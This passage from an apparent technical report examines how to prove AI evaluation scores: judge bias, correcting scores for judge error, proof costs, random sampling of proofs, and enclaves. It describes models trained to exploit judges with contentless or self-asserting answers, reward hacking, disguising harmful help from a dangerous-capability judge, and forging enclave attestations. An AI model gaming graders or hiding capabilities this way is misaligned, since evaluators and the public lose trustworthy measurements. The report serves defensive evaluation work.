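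The effect varies between judges and tests. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family on child-safety questions, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect in its panel. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results, Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with those of unrelated models.

Family bias is harder to rule out when the candidate model is secret. The proof may reveal the model's architecture, but not whether the developer started from the judge's weights or trained the model on the judge's writing. The parties can ask the developer to declare any such connection, but the reader would have to trust the declaration.

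### Judges that pass contentless answers

Some judges pass empty answers, even when the prompt includes the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this when a model they were training began to produce very short, empty responses and its judge kept rewarding them. They then tested ten empty responses on five benchmarks. The table shows how often judges passed them on one benchmark, which mixes questions from many subjects.

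| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Rate for the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Retrained judge, 32 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this weakness, because honest models rarely write contentless ones. A dishonest developer could exploit it by training a model to write something contentless whenever it can't answer a question. If the model can answer 300 of the 1,000 questions, a judge that passes 51.4% of the contentless answers to the other 700 would raise its score from 300 to about 660.

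Zhao and colleagues fixed most of the problem by retraining the judges. To 160,000 graded answers, they added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the contentless responses, although none of those responses had appeared in training. On another benchmark, the larger judge still passed up to about 5% of them. The retraining did not make the judges worse at ordinary grading. On 500 answers that people had also graded, the smaller judge's agreement with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90.

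Zhao and colleagues made the larger judge by retraining Qwen2.5-32B, the model Solberg used to measure Sable's speed. Retraining changes the weights but not the architecture, so proving the judge's verdict should take about as long as it would with the original model. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and asking them to reason first did not reliably help. The circuit can also check each output before the judge sees it and fail any that lacks a final answer in the required format.

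### When the developer knows the judge

If the parties publish the judge early, outsiders can find its weaknesses before the evaluation, but the developer can also train the candidate model to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$J(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+B(y)+\varepsilon,$$

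where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Training a model to raise $J$ can raise either of the first two terms. If confident wording or extra length raises $B$ more easily than better reasoning raises $r_{\text{true}}$, the model will learn to write confidently and at length.

Several experiments have produced large effects of this kind. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some trained models learned to assert that their answers were correct. Their answers scored 0.83 on average, but only 0.42 when the researchers regraded them with instructions not to reward such assertions alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found which keywords a judge rewarded and rewrote a prompt so that every answer began with them. If the developer of a candidate model used the public judge to grade answers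 during ordinary training, the model may already be tuned to score well with it, whether or not the developer intended this.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the effect by grading the same answers with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another family. If the gap between the two scores widens during training, the model is learning to produce what the first judge in particular rewards. A fixed difference in strictness would not widen the gap. The reader of a proved score can't observe the training, but an auditor could check whether the model's gap is unusually large compared with other models' gaps.

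The test's owner can make tuning harder by keeping the judge secret until the developer has committed to the outputs. The owner publishes a commitment to the judge's weights and prompt at the start and opens it afterwards. The developer then can't tune the model to that judge, and the owner can't switch judges after seeing the outputs. Outsiders can still test the judge once it is public, but they can't warn anyone about a bad judge in advance. The owner also needs a new judge for the next round. If the owner announces the architecture early, the developer can prepare the circuit before learning the weights.

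Alternatively, the parties can publish a pool of, say, ten judges and use a public random value to pick one after the developer has committed to the outputs. Outsiders can test all ten beforehand. If the developer has tuned its model to one judge and gains 100 points when that judge grades the outputs, its expected gain falls to 10 points. This protection is weaker if the judges share a bias, because tuning a model to one then also helps it with the others. The judges will also differ in strictness, so the parties must measure each one's error rates before they can compare scores. A developer that dislikes the draw might abandon the evaluation, which is another reason to report aborted runs.

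Using several judges reduces errors and family bias but requires several proofs per answer. If three judges each pass 10% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote passes only 2.8%. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement is smaller. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families was less biased towards each judge's own answers than that judge was, and at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes.

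All three methods still use language models to grade. Human regrading is the only one of the four replies that compares the verdicts with the standard the reader cares about. After the developer has committed to the verdicts, experts grade a random sample of perhaps 200 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. As with an auditor, the developer has to trust the experts with the secret outputs, and the reader has to trust their grades.

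The four replies work well together. For example, a pool of judges discourages tuning, and a human sample measures how much tuning happened anyway. If the parties can use only one, they should choose the human sample, because they can also use it to correct the score.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the parties know how often a judge errs, they can estimate how many outputs are really correct. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct outputs. A judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of truly correct outputs it passes, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of truly wrong outputs it fails. The judge also passes a share $1-q_0$ of the wrong outputs, so the observed pass rate is

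$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Suppose the judge passes 30% of the outputs and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected rate is

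$$\frac{0.30+0.90-1}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.20}{0.85}\approx 23.5\%.$$

About 235 of the 1,000 explanations are then correct. The judge passed some 224 of these, along with 76 wrong ones.

This judge's raw score overstates the true rate when less than two-thirds of the outputs are correct and understates it when more are. For example, a raw score of 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 94%. A judge with a specificity of 70% would pass 30% of the outputs of a model that got everything wrong, so a raw score of 30% would correspond to a true rate of zero.

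In practice, the parties have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by running the judge on a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that people have already graded. If it contains $m_1$ correct answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, and the test has $n$ outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

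With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about 16% to 29%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. A model with a low score has many wrong outputs, so a small error in the estimated false-pass rate affects many of them. Their rule would therefore divide the 200 labels into about 150 wrong answers and 50 correct ones.

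In their simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled answers, the intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

### Proving the judge's error rates

A reader who accepts the correction also has to believe the 95% and 90% figures. If the judge and the calibration set are both public, anyone can check the figures by running the judge on the set and counting how often its grades match the labels. If the labelled answers are secret, for example because they describe dangerous methods, whoever holds them can prove the counts instead.

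Let $z_j$ be 1 if people graded answer $j$ as correct and 0 otherwise, and let $g_j$ be the judge's grade. The circuit proves each $g_j$ as before and publishes four sums:

$$\sum_j z_j g_j,\qquad \sum_j z_j,\qquad \sum_j (1-z_j)(1-g_j),\qquad \sum_j (1-z_j).$$

The reader divides the first sum by the second to get the sensitivity, and the third by the fourth to get the specificity. Measuring these on 200 labelled answers adds about a fifth to the work of proving the verdicts on the running example's 1,000 outputs.

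The proof must use exactly the judge that grades the test, including its integer version and prompt. As with the test itself, the parties must also commit to the labelled answers first, so a prover can't leave any out. The proof doesn't show that the human labels are right. The graders can sign their labels so nobody can change them later, but the reader still has to trust the graders' competence.

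The calibration set should contain only outputs that were not used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose designers adjusted its prompt on outputs from 15 code repositories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. Using the same prompt on the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

### When the correction fails

The correction still works if the calibration set and the test contain different shares of correct answers, but it fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between them. Suppose the judge fails 90% of the wrong answers in the calibration set but only 80% of the candidate's wrong outputs, perhaps because the candidate writes more persuasively. If 23.5% of the outputs are correct, the judge will pass 37.6% of them, and the formula will lower this only to 32.5%.

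*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger errors when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with a single calibration set for both models widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

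The correction made the comparison worse because it divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, called *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the test. Even on mathematics questions, where the judge showed no clear difference in quality between the two models, the shared correction turned a true difference of 0.3 points into one of −8.9.

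Tuning a candidate to score well with a judge causes this kind of mismatch. The candidate learns to write wrong answers that the judge passes, so the judge's specificity is lower on the candidate's outputs than on other models' outputs. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer benefits from the opposite error and could train the model to give harmful help in a form that the judge fails to recognise, which would lower the judge's sensitivity. A calibration set made from other models' answers would not reveal either drop.

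The parties should therefore calibrate the judge on the candidate's own outputs, using the random sample that people regrade. They can then use an estimator called PPI++, which starts with the human grades and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

$\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that people passed, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's pass rates on all the outputs and on the sample. Suppose people pass 23% of the 200 sampled outputs, while the judge passes 28% of the sample and 30% of all 1,000. The sample was probably slightly worse than the full set, so the estimate should rise a little. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the judge's quality. Here it is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 24.5%. For a useless judge it is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on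 the human grades.

If the true rate is near 23.5%, grading 200 random outputs by hand and ignoring the judge gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, slightly better than the ordinary correction with 200 labelled answers. Combining the same 200 human grades with the judge's 1,000 verdicts reduces the margin to about 4 points. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges made the ordinary correction more precise than human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

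The ordinary correction remains useful when people can't read the candidate's outputs, or when the parties want to reuse one set of labels for many models. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model before reusing labels this way, and publishing those rates with confidence intervals. A proved score should come with the same rates and intervals, the raw pass rate, and the size and source of the calibration set.

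PPI++ can't fully correct for a poor judge either. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Human grades also contain errors, especially on open-ended questions. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained graders chose the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. The parties should therefore have at least two people grade each sampled output and should publish how often the graders agreed, because no correction can make a score more reliable than the human grades it relies on.

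## Working out the cost of proved grading

A developer who already plans to prove the candidate model's inference can estimate how much the grading will add. For text matching and unit tests, the developer can count transitions or cycles. A judge is quicker to estimate because it and the candidate are both language models, so similar provers can handle both.

### Comparing the judge with the candidate

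The time needed to prove a language model's run grows roughly with the number of tokens and with the number of *active parameters*, the weights that the model uses for each token. Let $P_J$ and $P_C$ be the active parameters of the judge and the candidate, and let $T_J$ and $T_C$ be the tokens that each processes per question, including the prompt. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost of proving the verdicts}}{\text{cost of proving the outputs}}\approx\frac{P_J\,T_J}{P_C\,T_C}.$$

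For example, suppose a 32-billion-parameter candidate reads a 100-token question and writes a 1,000-token answer. A judge of the same size reads the answer plus 500 tokens of other material, so the grading takes about 1.4 times as much computation as the inference (1,500/1,100). With a 3-billion-parameter judge, it would take about 0.13 times as much. The ratio would be roughly the same with the larger judge if the candidate had ten times as many active parameters.

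The formula underestimates the cost of long prompts because attention takes up a growing share of the work as prompts get longer, reaching about half in a 16,384-token Sable proof. Proving time also depends on the number of attention heads. Qwen3-32B has about as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 query heads instead of 40, and Solberg took 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of it, compared with 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B.

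Short prompts also take longer to prove per token than the formula predicts, because part of the work doesn't depend on length. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) breaks down the running time of several provers. DeepProve took 270 seconds for a 64-token prompt and 1,278 seconds for 1,024 tokens, less than five times as long for sixteen times the tokens. Opening the commitment to the weights is one part of the work that doesn't depend on length. It took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens in a system that proves fine-tuning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model.

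The largest errors come from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters, so scaling down from Qwen2.5-32B gives an estimate of about 9 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Sable took 84.7 seconds, partly because the work for attention and for committing to all 30.5 billion weights doesn't shrink when fewer experts are used. The size of this error depends on the prover, since FlashProve is about as efficient per active parameter on its mixture-of-experts model as Sable is on a dense one. A developer should use a measured time for the judge's own architecture if one exists.

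Setup adds to the total time. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to its model's weights, and Sable takes about 24 minutes to compile its software on a new machine. This matters little for 1,000 verdicts, but setup could take longer than proving 20. A final step that combines or shortens the proofs also adds time that the formula leaves out.

### The bill for three graders

If the candidate in the running example has 32 billion parameters, proving its million output tokens with Sable takes the 6.3 hours estimated earlier and costs about $16 at Solberg's price of $2.50 an hour for the graphics card.

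Text matching adds almost no work when done inside the inference proof. It takes four million lookups, while Sable makes about 26 million for a single token of Qwen2.5-32B.

**Unit tests** on 1,000 short functions cost $0.73 under the earlier assumptions, or $1.42 if 50 submissions time out. Using the slower zkVM speeds that ZKsync published would not make this estimate more reliable, because those speeds were measured on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers.

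**A judge** costs much more. Suppose the parties allow prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and pad every prompt to that length to hide the output's length. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, each verdict takes 92.5 seconds to prove, so 1,000 verdicts take about 26 GPU-hours and cost $64. Running the same integer judge without a proof would take about half an hour and cost $1.30.

| Grader for 1,000 outputs | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost relative to proving the inference |
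|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching inside the inference proof | Almost none | Under $0.01 | Almost none |
| Unit tests, no time-outs | 1.4 | $0.73 | 0.05 |
| Unit tests, 50 time-outs | 2.8 | $1.42 | 0.09 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, 4,096 tokens | 2.4 | $6 | 0.4 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, 1,500 tokens | 9.4 | $24 | 1.5 |
| The same judge, 4,096 tokens, four verdicts per proof | 17.6 | $44 | 2.8 |
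| The same judge, 4,096 tokens, one verdict per proof | 25.7 | $64 | 4.1 |

The figures for the small judge and for 1,500-token prompts are scaled down from measurements of larger workloads, so they are probably too low. The $64 estimate agrees fairly well with another system's speed. Xia and colleagues list 53 tokens a second for Attestable's prover on a 31-billion-parameter model, based on the company's own announcement. At that rate, the same 4.1 million tokens would take about 21 hours on an H100.

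Sable does not provide zero knowledge, so none of the judge figures includes its cost. FlashProve does provide it and runs at a similar speed, which suggests that hiding the outputs need not multiply the cost, though FlashProve runs on a different card and with much shorter prompts.

### Several judges or repeated votes

Proving every verdict would cost $193 with three judges of this size and $321 with five votes per output. But the developer only needs to prove enough verdicts to establish the majority. It can first run all three judges without proofs to see how each one votes. At least two of any three pass-or-fail verdicts agree, and those two settle the majority, so the developer has to prove only two verdicts per output, for $128. With five votes, three proofs are enough, for $193.

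The developer cannot cheat by choosing which verdicts to prove, because each judge can return only one verdict on a given input with a fixed seed. However, if the developer proves only some of the verdicts, the reader does not learn how often the judges disagreed. If the parties want to publish that rate, the developer has to prove all the verdicts.

Repeated votes by one judge can take even less computation to prove. If the judge replies with a single token, every vote uses the same scores for "pass" and "fail", and only the random choice between them differs. One proof of the scores can therefore cover five votes. In one of Solberg's tests, proving the random choice of 16 tokens added 304 lookups to a proof that already had 108 billion. The repeated votes add little information, since the scores already give the probability of each verdict. Only a judge that writes out its reasoning has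 to run separately for each vote.

### Checking 1,000 proofs

The auditor also has to download and check the proofs. A Sable proof for one 4,096-token verdict is 134.8 MiB, so 1,000 of them total about 141 GB. Checking each one takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, or 5.2 hours for all 1,000. If each proof covers four verdicts, the auditor downloads 63 GB and finishes in under two hours. Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to need only a few seconds per proof, because most of the 18.8 seconds is spent running slow interpreted code.

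An auditor can download 141 GB to check one score, but few members of the public would. 1,000 FlashProve proofs, at about 18.8 MB each, would take up 19 GB. Attestable's proofs are between 4.4 and 7.9 MiB each, so 1,000 of them would take up between 5 and 8 GB.

The type of commitment affects these sizes. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with elliptic-curve commitments and with a hash-based one. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, at 6.56 MB, but it took about a third less time to generate and 60% less to verify. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

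Recursion, which zkVMs already use, could replace the 1,000 proofs with one short proof. For Sable, Solberg has built only the hashing part of the circuit, and estimates that the hashing in one verification would take about 5.5 seconds to prove. Over 1,000 verdicts, that would add 1.5 hours and about $4. The full cost will be higher, because the circuit still lacks the verifier's field arithmetic and the outer layers that would provide zero knowledge.

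### Proving a random sample of the grades

The developer can save much more by proving only a random sample of the verdicts, along with a proof that all 1,000 committed grades add up to the published total. If a share $f$ of the grades is false, a sample of $k$ contains at least one false grade with probability of about $1-(1-f)^k$. With $f=5\%$ and $k=90$, this is about 99%. The exact figure for 50 false grades among 1,000 is 99.2%, because no output is drawn twice. Proving 90 verdicts costs about $6 instead of $64. The developer can also prove the inference for only the same 90 outputs, since a false output is as harmful as a false grade. The total cost then falls from about $80 to about $7.

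If all $k$ proofs succeed, the reader can use the formula to limit how many grades might be false. A share $f$ of false grades would escape the sample with probability $(1-f)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{3}{k},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For $k=90$, the 95% upper bound is 3.3%, or 33 grades, so a published score of 620 supports a claim of at least 587. If the reader also corrects the score for the judge's errors, the correction magnifies this uncertainty. For the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, it divides 3.3 points by 0.85 and gets 3.9.

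The sample limits the error in the score but doesn't prove the exact score. If a developer falsifies a single grade, a sample of 90 will miss it 91% of the time. That hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether a model passes about 60% or about 70% of the questions, but if a rule requires a score of 600 and the developer reports exactly 600, one false grade could decide the outcome.

The required sample therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold. If the developer reports 620, the true total can be below 600 only if at least 21 passes are false. The sample must be large enough to detect a problem when 21 passes are false, but it doesn't have to detect one when only a single pass is false.

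The auditor can also draw only from the reported passes, since a developer that wants a high score has no reason to falsify a fail. To allow this, the developer commits to a list of the passed outputs and proves that no output appears twice. The draw reveals that the selected outputs passed, which should be harmless for long explanations. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the auditor would draw from the fails instead.

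The table shows how many outputs the auditor must draw to have at least a 95% chance of catching a developer whose true total is below 600.

| Reported score | False passes needed to reach it | Draws from all 1,000 outputs | Draws from the passes only | Cost of proving the passes drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 950 | 570 | $37 |
| 605 | 6 | 393 | 237 | $15 |
| 620 | 21 | 132 | 82 | $5 |
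| 650 | 51 | 56 | 36 | $2 |
| 700 | 101 | 28 | 19 | $1 |

When the reported score is near the threshold, the developer may as well prove every verdict. The parties can agree before the run on a rule that sets the sample size based on the reported score.

The random value must come from a source the developer doesn't control, after the developer has committed to the grades. Many proof systems derive their random choices by hashing the prover's commitments. If the sample of grades were chosen this way, a developer could change a random string in its commitment and hash again until the sample missed all the false grades. With 50 false grades and 90 draws, about one attempt in 130 would succeed, and each attempt takes a fraction of a second.

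A larger sample can make up for such retries, but the size needed quickly becomes impractical. Song uses 315 samples when the prover derives the randomness and 153 when it comes from outside, though the smaller sample also accepts a higher chance of error. The 315 samples allow for $2^{64}$ attempts and keep the chance that any of them succeeds below $2^{-40}$. By that standard, catching false grades that make up 5% of the total would take about 1,400 samples, more than the number of outputs in the test.

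The parties also need a strict penalty. If the developer only had to correct the false grades that the sample exposed, it would lose nothing by submitting them. A single false grade or missing proof should void the whole score.

Xia and colleagues call this approach "commit first, prove later", and say it is an open question how sampling rates translate into guarantees of detection. The calculation is simple for grades, because each one is either right or wrong and the developer proves every sampled grade in full. It is harder when a system samples steps within a single run of a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a system that opens random paths through the recorded computation, which reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the system caught attempts to swap the model's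 output scores, a change that could turn a judge's "fail" into "pass". These results are encouraging but cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

### What would lower the bill

Proving has already become much faster. At the speed of zkLLM, from 2024, the 1,000 padded verdicts would take about 1,100 GPU-hours instead of 26. Part of the improvement comes from newer graphics cards.

Further savings are hard to get by speeding up any single step. Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found that the slowest step depends on the system and the length of the input. In zkLLM, opening commitments took 35.9% of the time at 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens that share fell to 25.5%, while the share spent generating the witness (recomputing the model's values in the finite field) rose to 44.0%. A chip that opened commitments twice as fast would save about 18% of the time on the shorter input and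 13% on the longer one.

Chimera, a GPU system reviewed by Xia and colleagues, shows the same effect. It made sumcheck about eight times faster, but the whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster because the commitments then took up most of the time. Of the 20 hardware designs in the review, nine mainly speed up operations used in older kinds of proof. None focuses on lookups, which language-model provers use heavily, and only three have reported tests on machine-learning models or circuits, all of them convolutional networks. Results from current accelerators are therefore little guide to how much specialised hardware could speed up proofs of a judge's grading.

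Software changes have had mixed effects on proving time. Xia and colleagues made four plausible improvements to zkLLM, but its proving time only went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because the gains and losses cancelled out. Solberg cut the time for a 4,096-token proof in Sable from 134 to 101 seconds with a set of changes that mainly removed delays between the processor and the graphics card.

More memory might help a developer with many verdicts to prove. Putting several verdicts in one proof spreads the fixed work on the judge's weights across them, but Sable runs out of memory on a 96 GB card with eight 4,096-token prompts. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, moving data took at most 8% of the proving time, but some proofs failed for lack of memory. One fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB card but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card.

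Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one needs no new technology and, by the formula, saves about $58. But a less accurate judge requires more human grading to estimate its error rates and correct its score. On VerifierBench, the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier judge was right 90.8% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter one 85.0%. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy, the smaller one needs about twice as many human-labelled answers for an equally precise corrected score. At ten minutes per answer, going from 200 labels to 400 takes an extra 33 hours of expert time, which would cost far more than $58. The smaller judge saves money only if it is nearly as accurate on the outputs in question, or if the parties can reuse its human labels across many evaluations.

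## Grading in trusted hardware or by re-execution instead

Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on the 1,000 outputs costs about $1.30, while proving its verdicts costs $64. If the reader will trust something other than a proof, the parties can avoid most of the extra cost by running the grader in hardware designed to resist tampering, or by having a second party repeat the grading and compare the results.

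### Running the grader in an enclave

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to keep the computer's owner from reading it. It also hashes the software that starts in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key held in the chip. A reader can use this signed statement, called an *attestation*, to check which program started.

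An enclave can run any grader unchanged. A judge can still use floating-point arithmetic, and a coding test can use the files, threads and extra processes that are hard to prove in a zkVM.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an early prototype for AI evaluations. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates an encryption key. Its attestation covers both the image and the key.
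2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and data, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the uploaded code from interfering with the software around it.
4. The enclave releases only the overall result, with an attestation that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A public log stores the attestation.

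Neither organisation sees the other's secrets, so they don't need a joint proof. Each answer that customers later receive can come with an attestation that the scored model produced it.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and generated only 1.84 tokens a second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times the $2.61 for the same number of processor cores without an enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU ($0.12). The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the processor cores without an enclave. Generating the running example's million tokens in the enclave would have taken more than six days and cost $58.

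GPUs with built-in enclave support have since removed most of this overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, compared the same machine with its protections on and off. They found that well-configured systems lost only 1 to 3% of their speed, but standard software lost 30 to 40%. One cause of the slowdown is that the system encrypts each command to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds, and generating a token can take over 180 commands. Bundling the commands avoids most of this delay.

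When a model runs on several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them. This affects judges more than most models, because they read long prompts and write short replies. In a test on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, the overhead was about 14% for 256-token replies and about 1% for 2,048-token replies. A judge that fits on one GPU avoids the overhead of encrypting that traffic. With patched software, the total overhead for a 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 was usually about 1%. At that rate, grading the 1,000 outputs in an enclave would add only a cent or two to the $1.30.

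### How a developer could forge an attestation

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that an attestation shows which code the enclave loaded, but not that the code is correct, so someone has to check the grader's source code, as with a zkVM. The primer also states that the design relies on the machine's host not to attack it physically. In an evaluation, the host may be the developer, who benefits from a false score.

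Physical attacks have become cheap. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. The board makes the memory discard selected writes and blocks the error signal that would alert the processor. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because its encryption does not check whether data is up to date.

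On Intel's TDX, a widely used enclave system, the attack lets someone change the hash that identifies their own enclave's software. A developer could start a grader that passes every answer, replace its hash with that of the agreed grader, and obtain a valid attestation for a perfect score. Installing the board requires brief access to the machine, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, stole a signing key that Intel's attestations depend on. Intel's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so they could recover the key by watching the memory traffic for repeats, with equipment costing under $1,000. They could then sign attestations for programs running outside any enclave. They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. According to Chuang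 and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls the host's software can stop an AMD processor from setting up its memory protections, then read an enclave's data or forge its attestations.

Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Their prototype ran on Amazon's hardware, but they say the protocol also works with the Intel and AMD systems that these researchers have attacked.

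An attacker could also steal the secret outputs or reference answers. *SKYFALL* extracts data from AMD enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache. In another attack, a test owner checks a genuine enclave's attestation but unknowingly sends the encrypted data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this attack.

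The parties can reduce the physical risk by using a cloud provider's machines instead of the developer's. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from the provider that the machine is in its data centre. The reader then has to trust both the chip maker and the cloud provider. This approach helps little if the developer owns the cloud or if an attacker controls the host's software.

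Outside experts also struggle to check the chip maker's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU enclaves, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Choosing whom to trust with a private test

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform that lets a developer and a test owner choose from five arrangements, depending on whom they trust. The researchers measured three of these with Llama 2 7B on an H100.

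| Arrangement | Whom the parties must trust | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the model on the owner's questions | Developer, not to train on the questions | – |
| Test owner runs an open-weight model | Test owner, to evaluate it correctly | – |
| Third party runs the test | Third party, with both sides' secrets | 0.0530 s |
| Enclave runs the test | Makers of the hardware | 0.0535 s |
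| Both sides compute on encrypted data | Each other, to follow the protocol | 12.3 s |

The enclave took about 1% longer than the third party's ordinary computer. Computing on encrypted data took about 230 times as long, and the two sides would have had to exchange 199 terabytes to evaluate 5,153 samples.

That method, a form of multi-party computation, also assumes that both sides run the agreed code faithfully, though a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to cheat. Stronger versions catch such cheating but take more computation. Even these protect the two participants from each other without giving outsiders any proof, so a developer and test owner who colluded could publish any score.

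TRUCE's basic example compares each output with a stored label. For long explanations, whoever runs the test would also have to run a judge.

### Repeating the grading

If the developer lets an auditor read the outputs, the auditor can check them against the commitments in the inference proof and rerun the grader. For text matching or short unit tests, this takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The reader has to trust the auditor's report, but several auditors can repeat the work independently.

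Repeating a judge's work is harder because floating-point results depend on the order of additions, which can vary between machines. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Differences like this can change borderline verdicts. A developer caught with a false "pass" could blame rounding, and the auditor could not disprove it.

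Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Two widely used inference programs gave identical results, down to the last bit, on different GPUs of the same type. For an auditor to reproduce a run, the developer must record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, including their numerical format
- how the system divided the model among GPUs
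- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests processed together at each step

The content of the other requests made no difference, except with software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found such software only in some models with integer weights.

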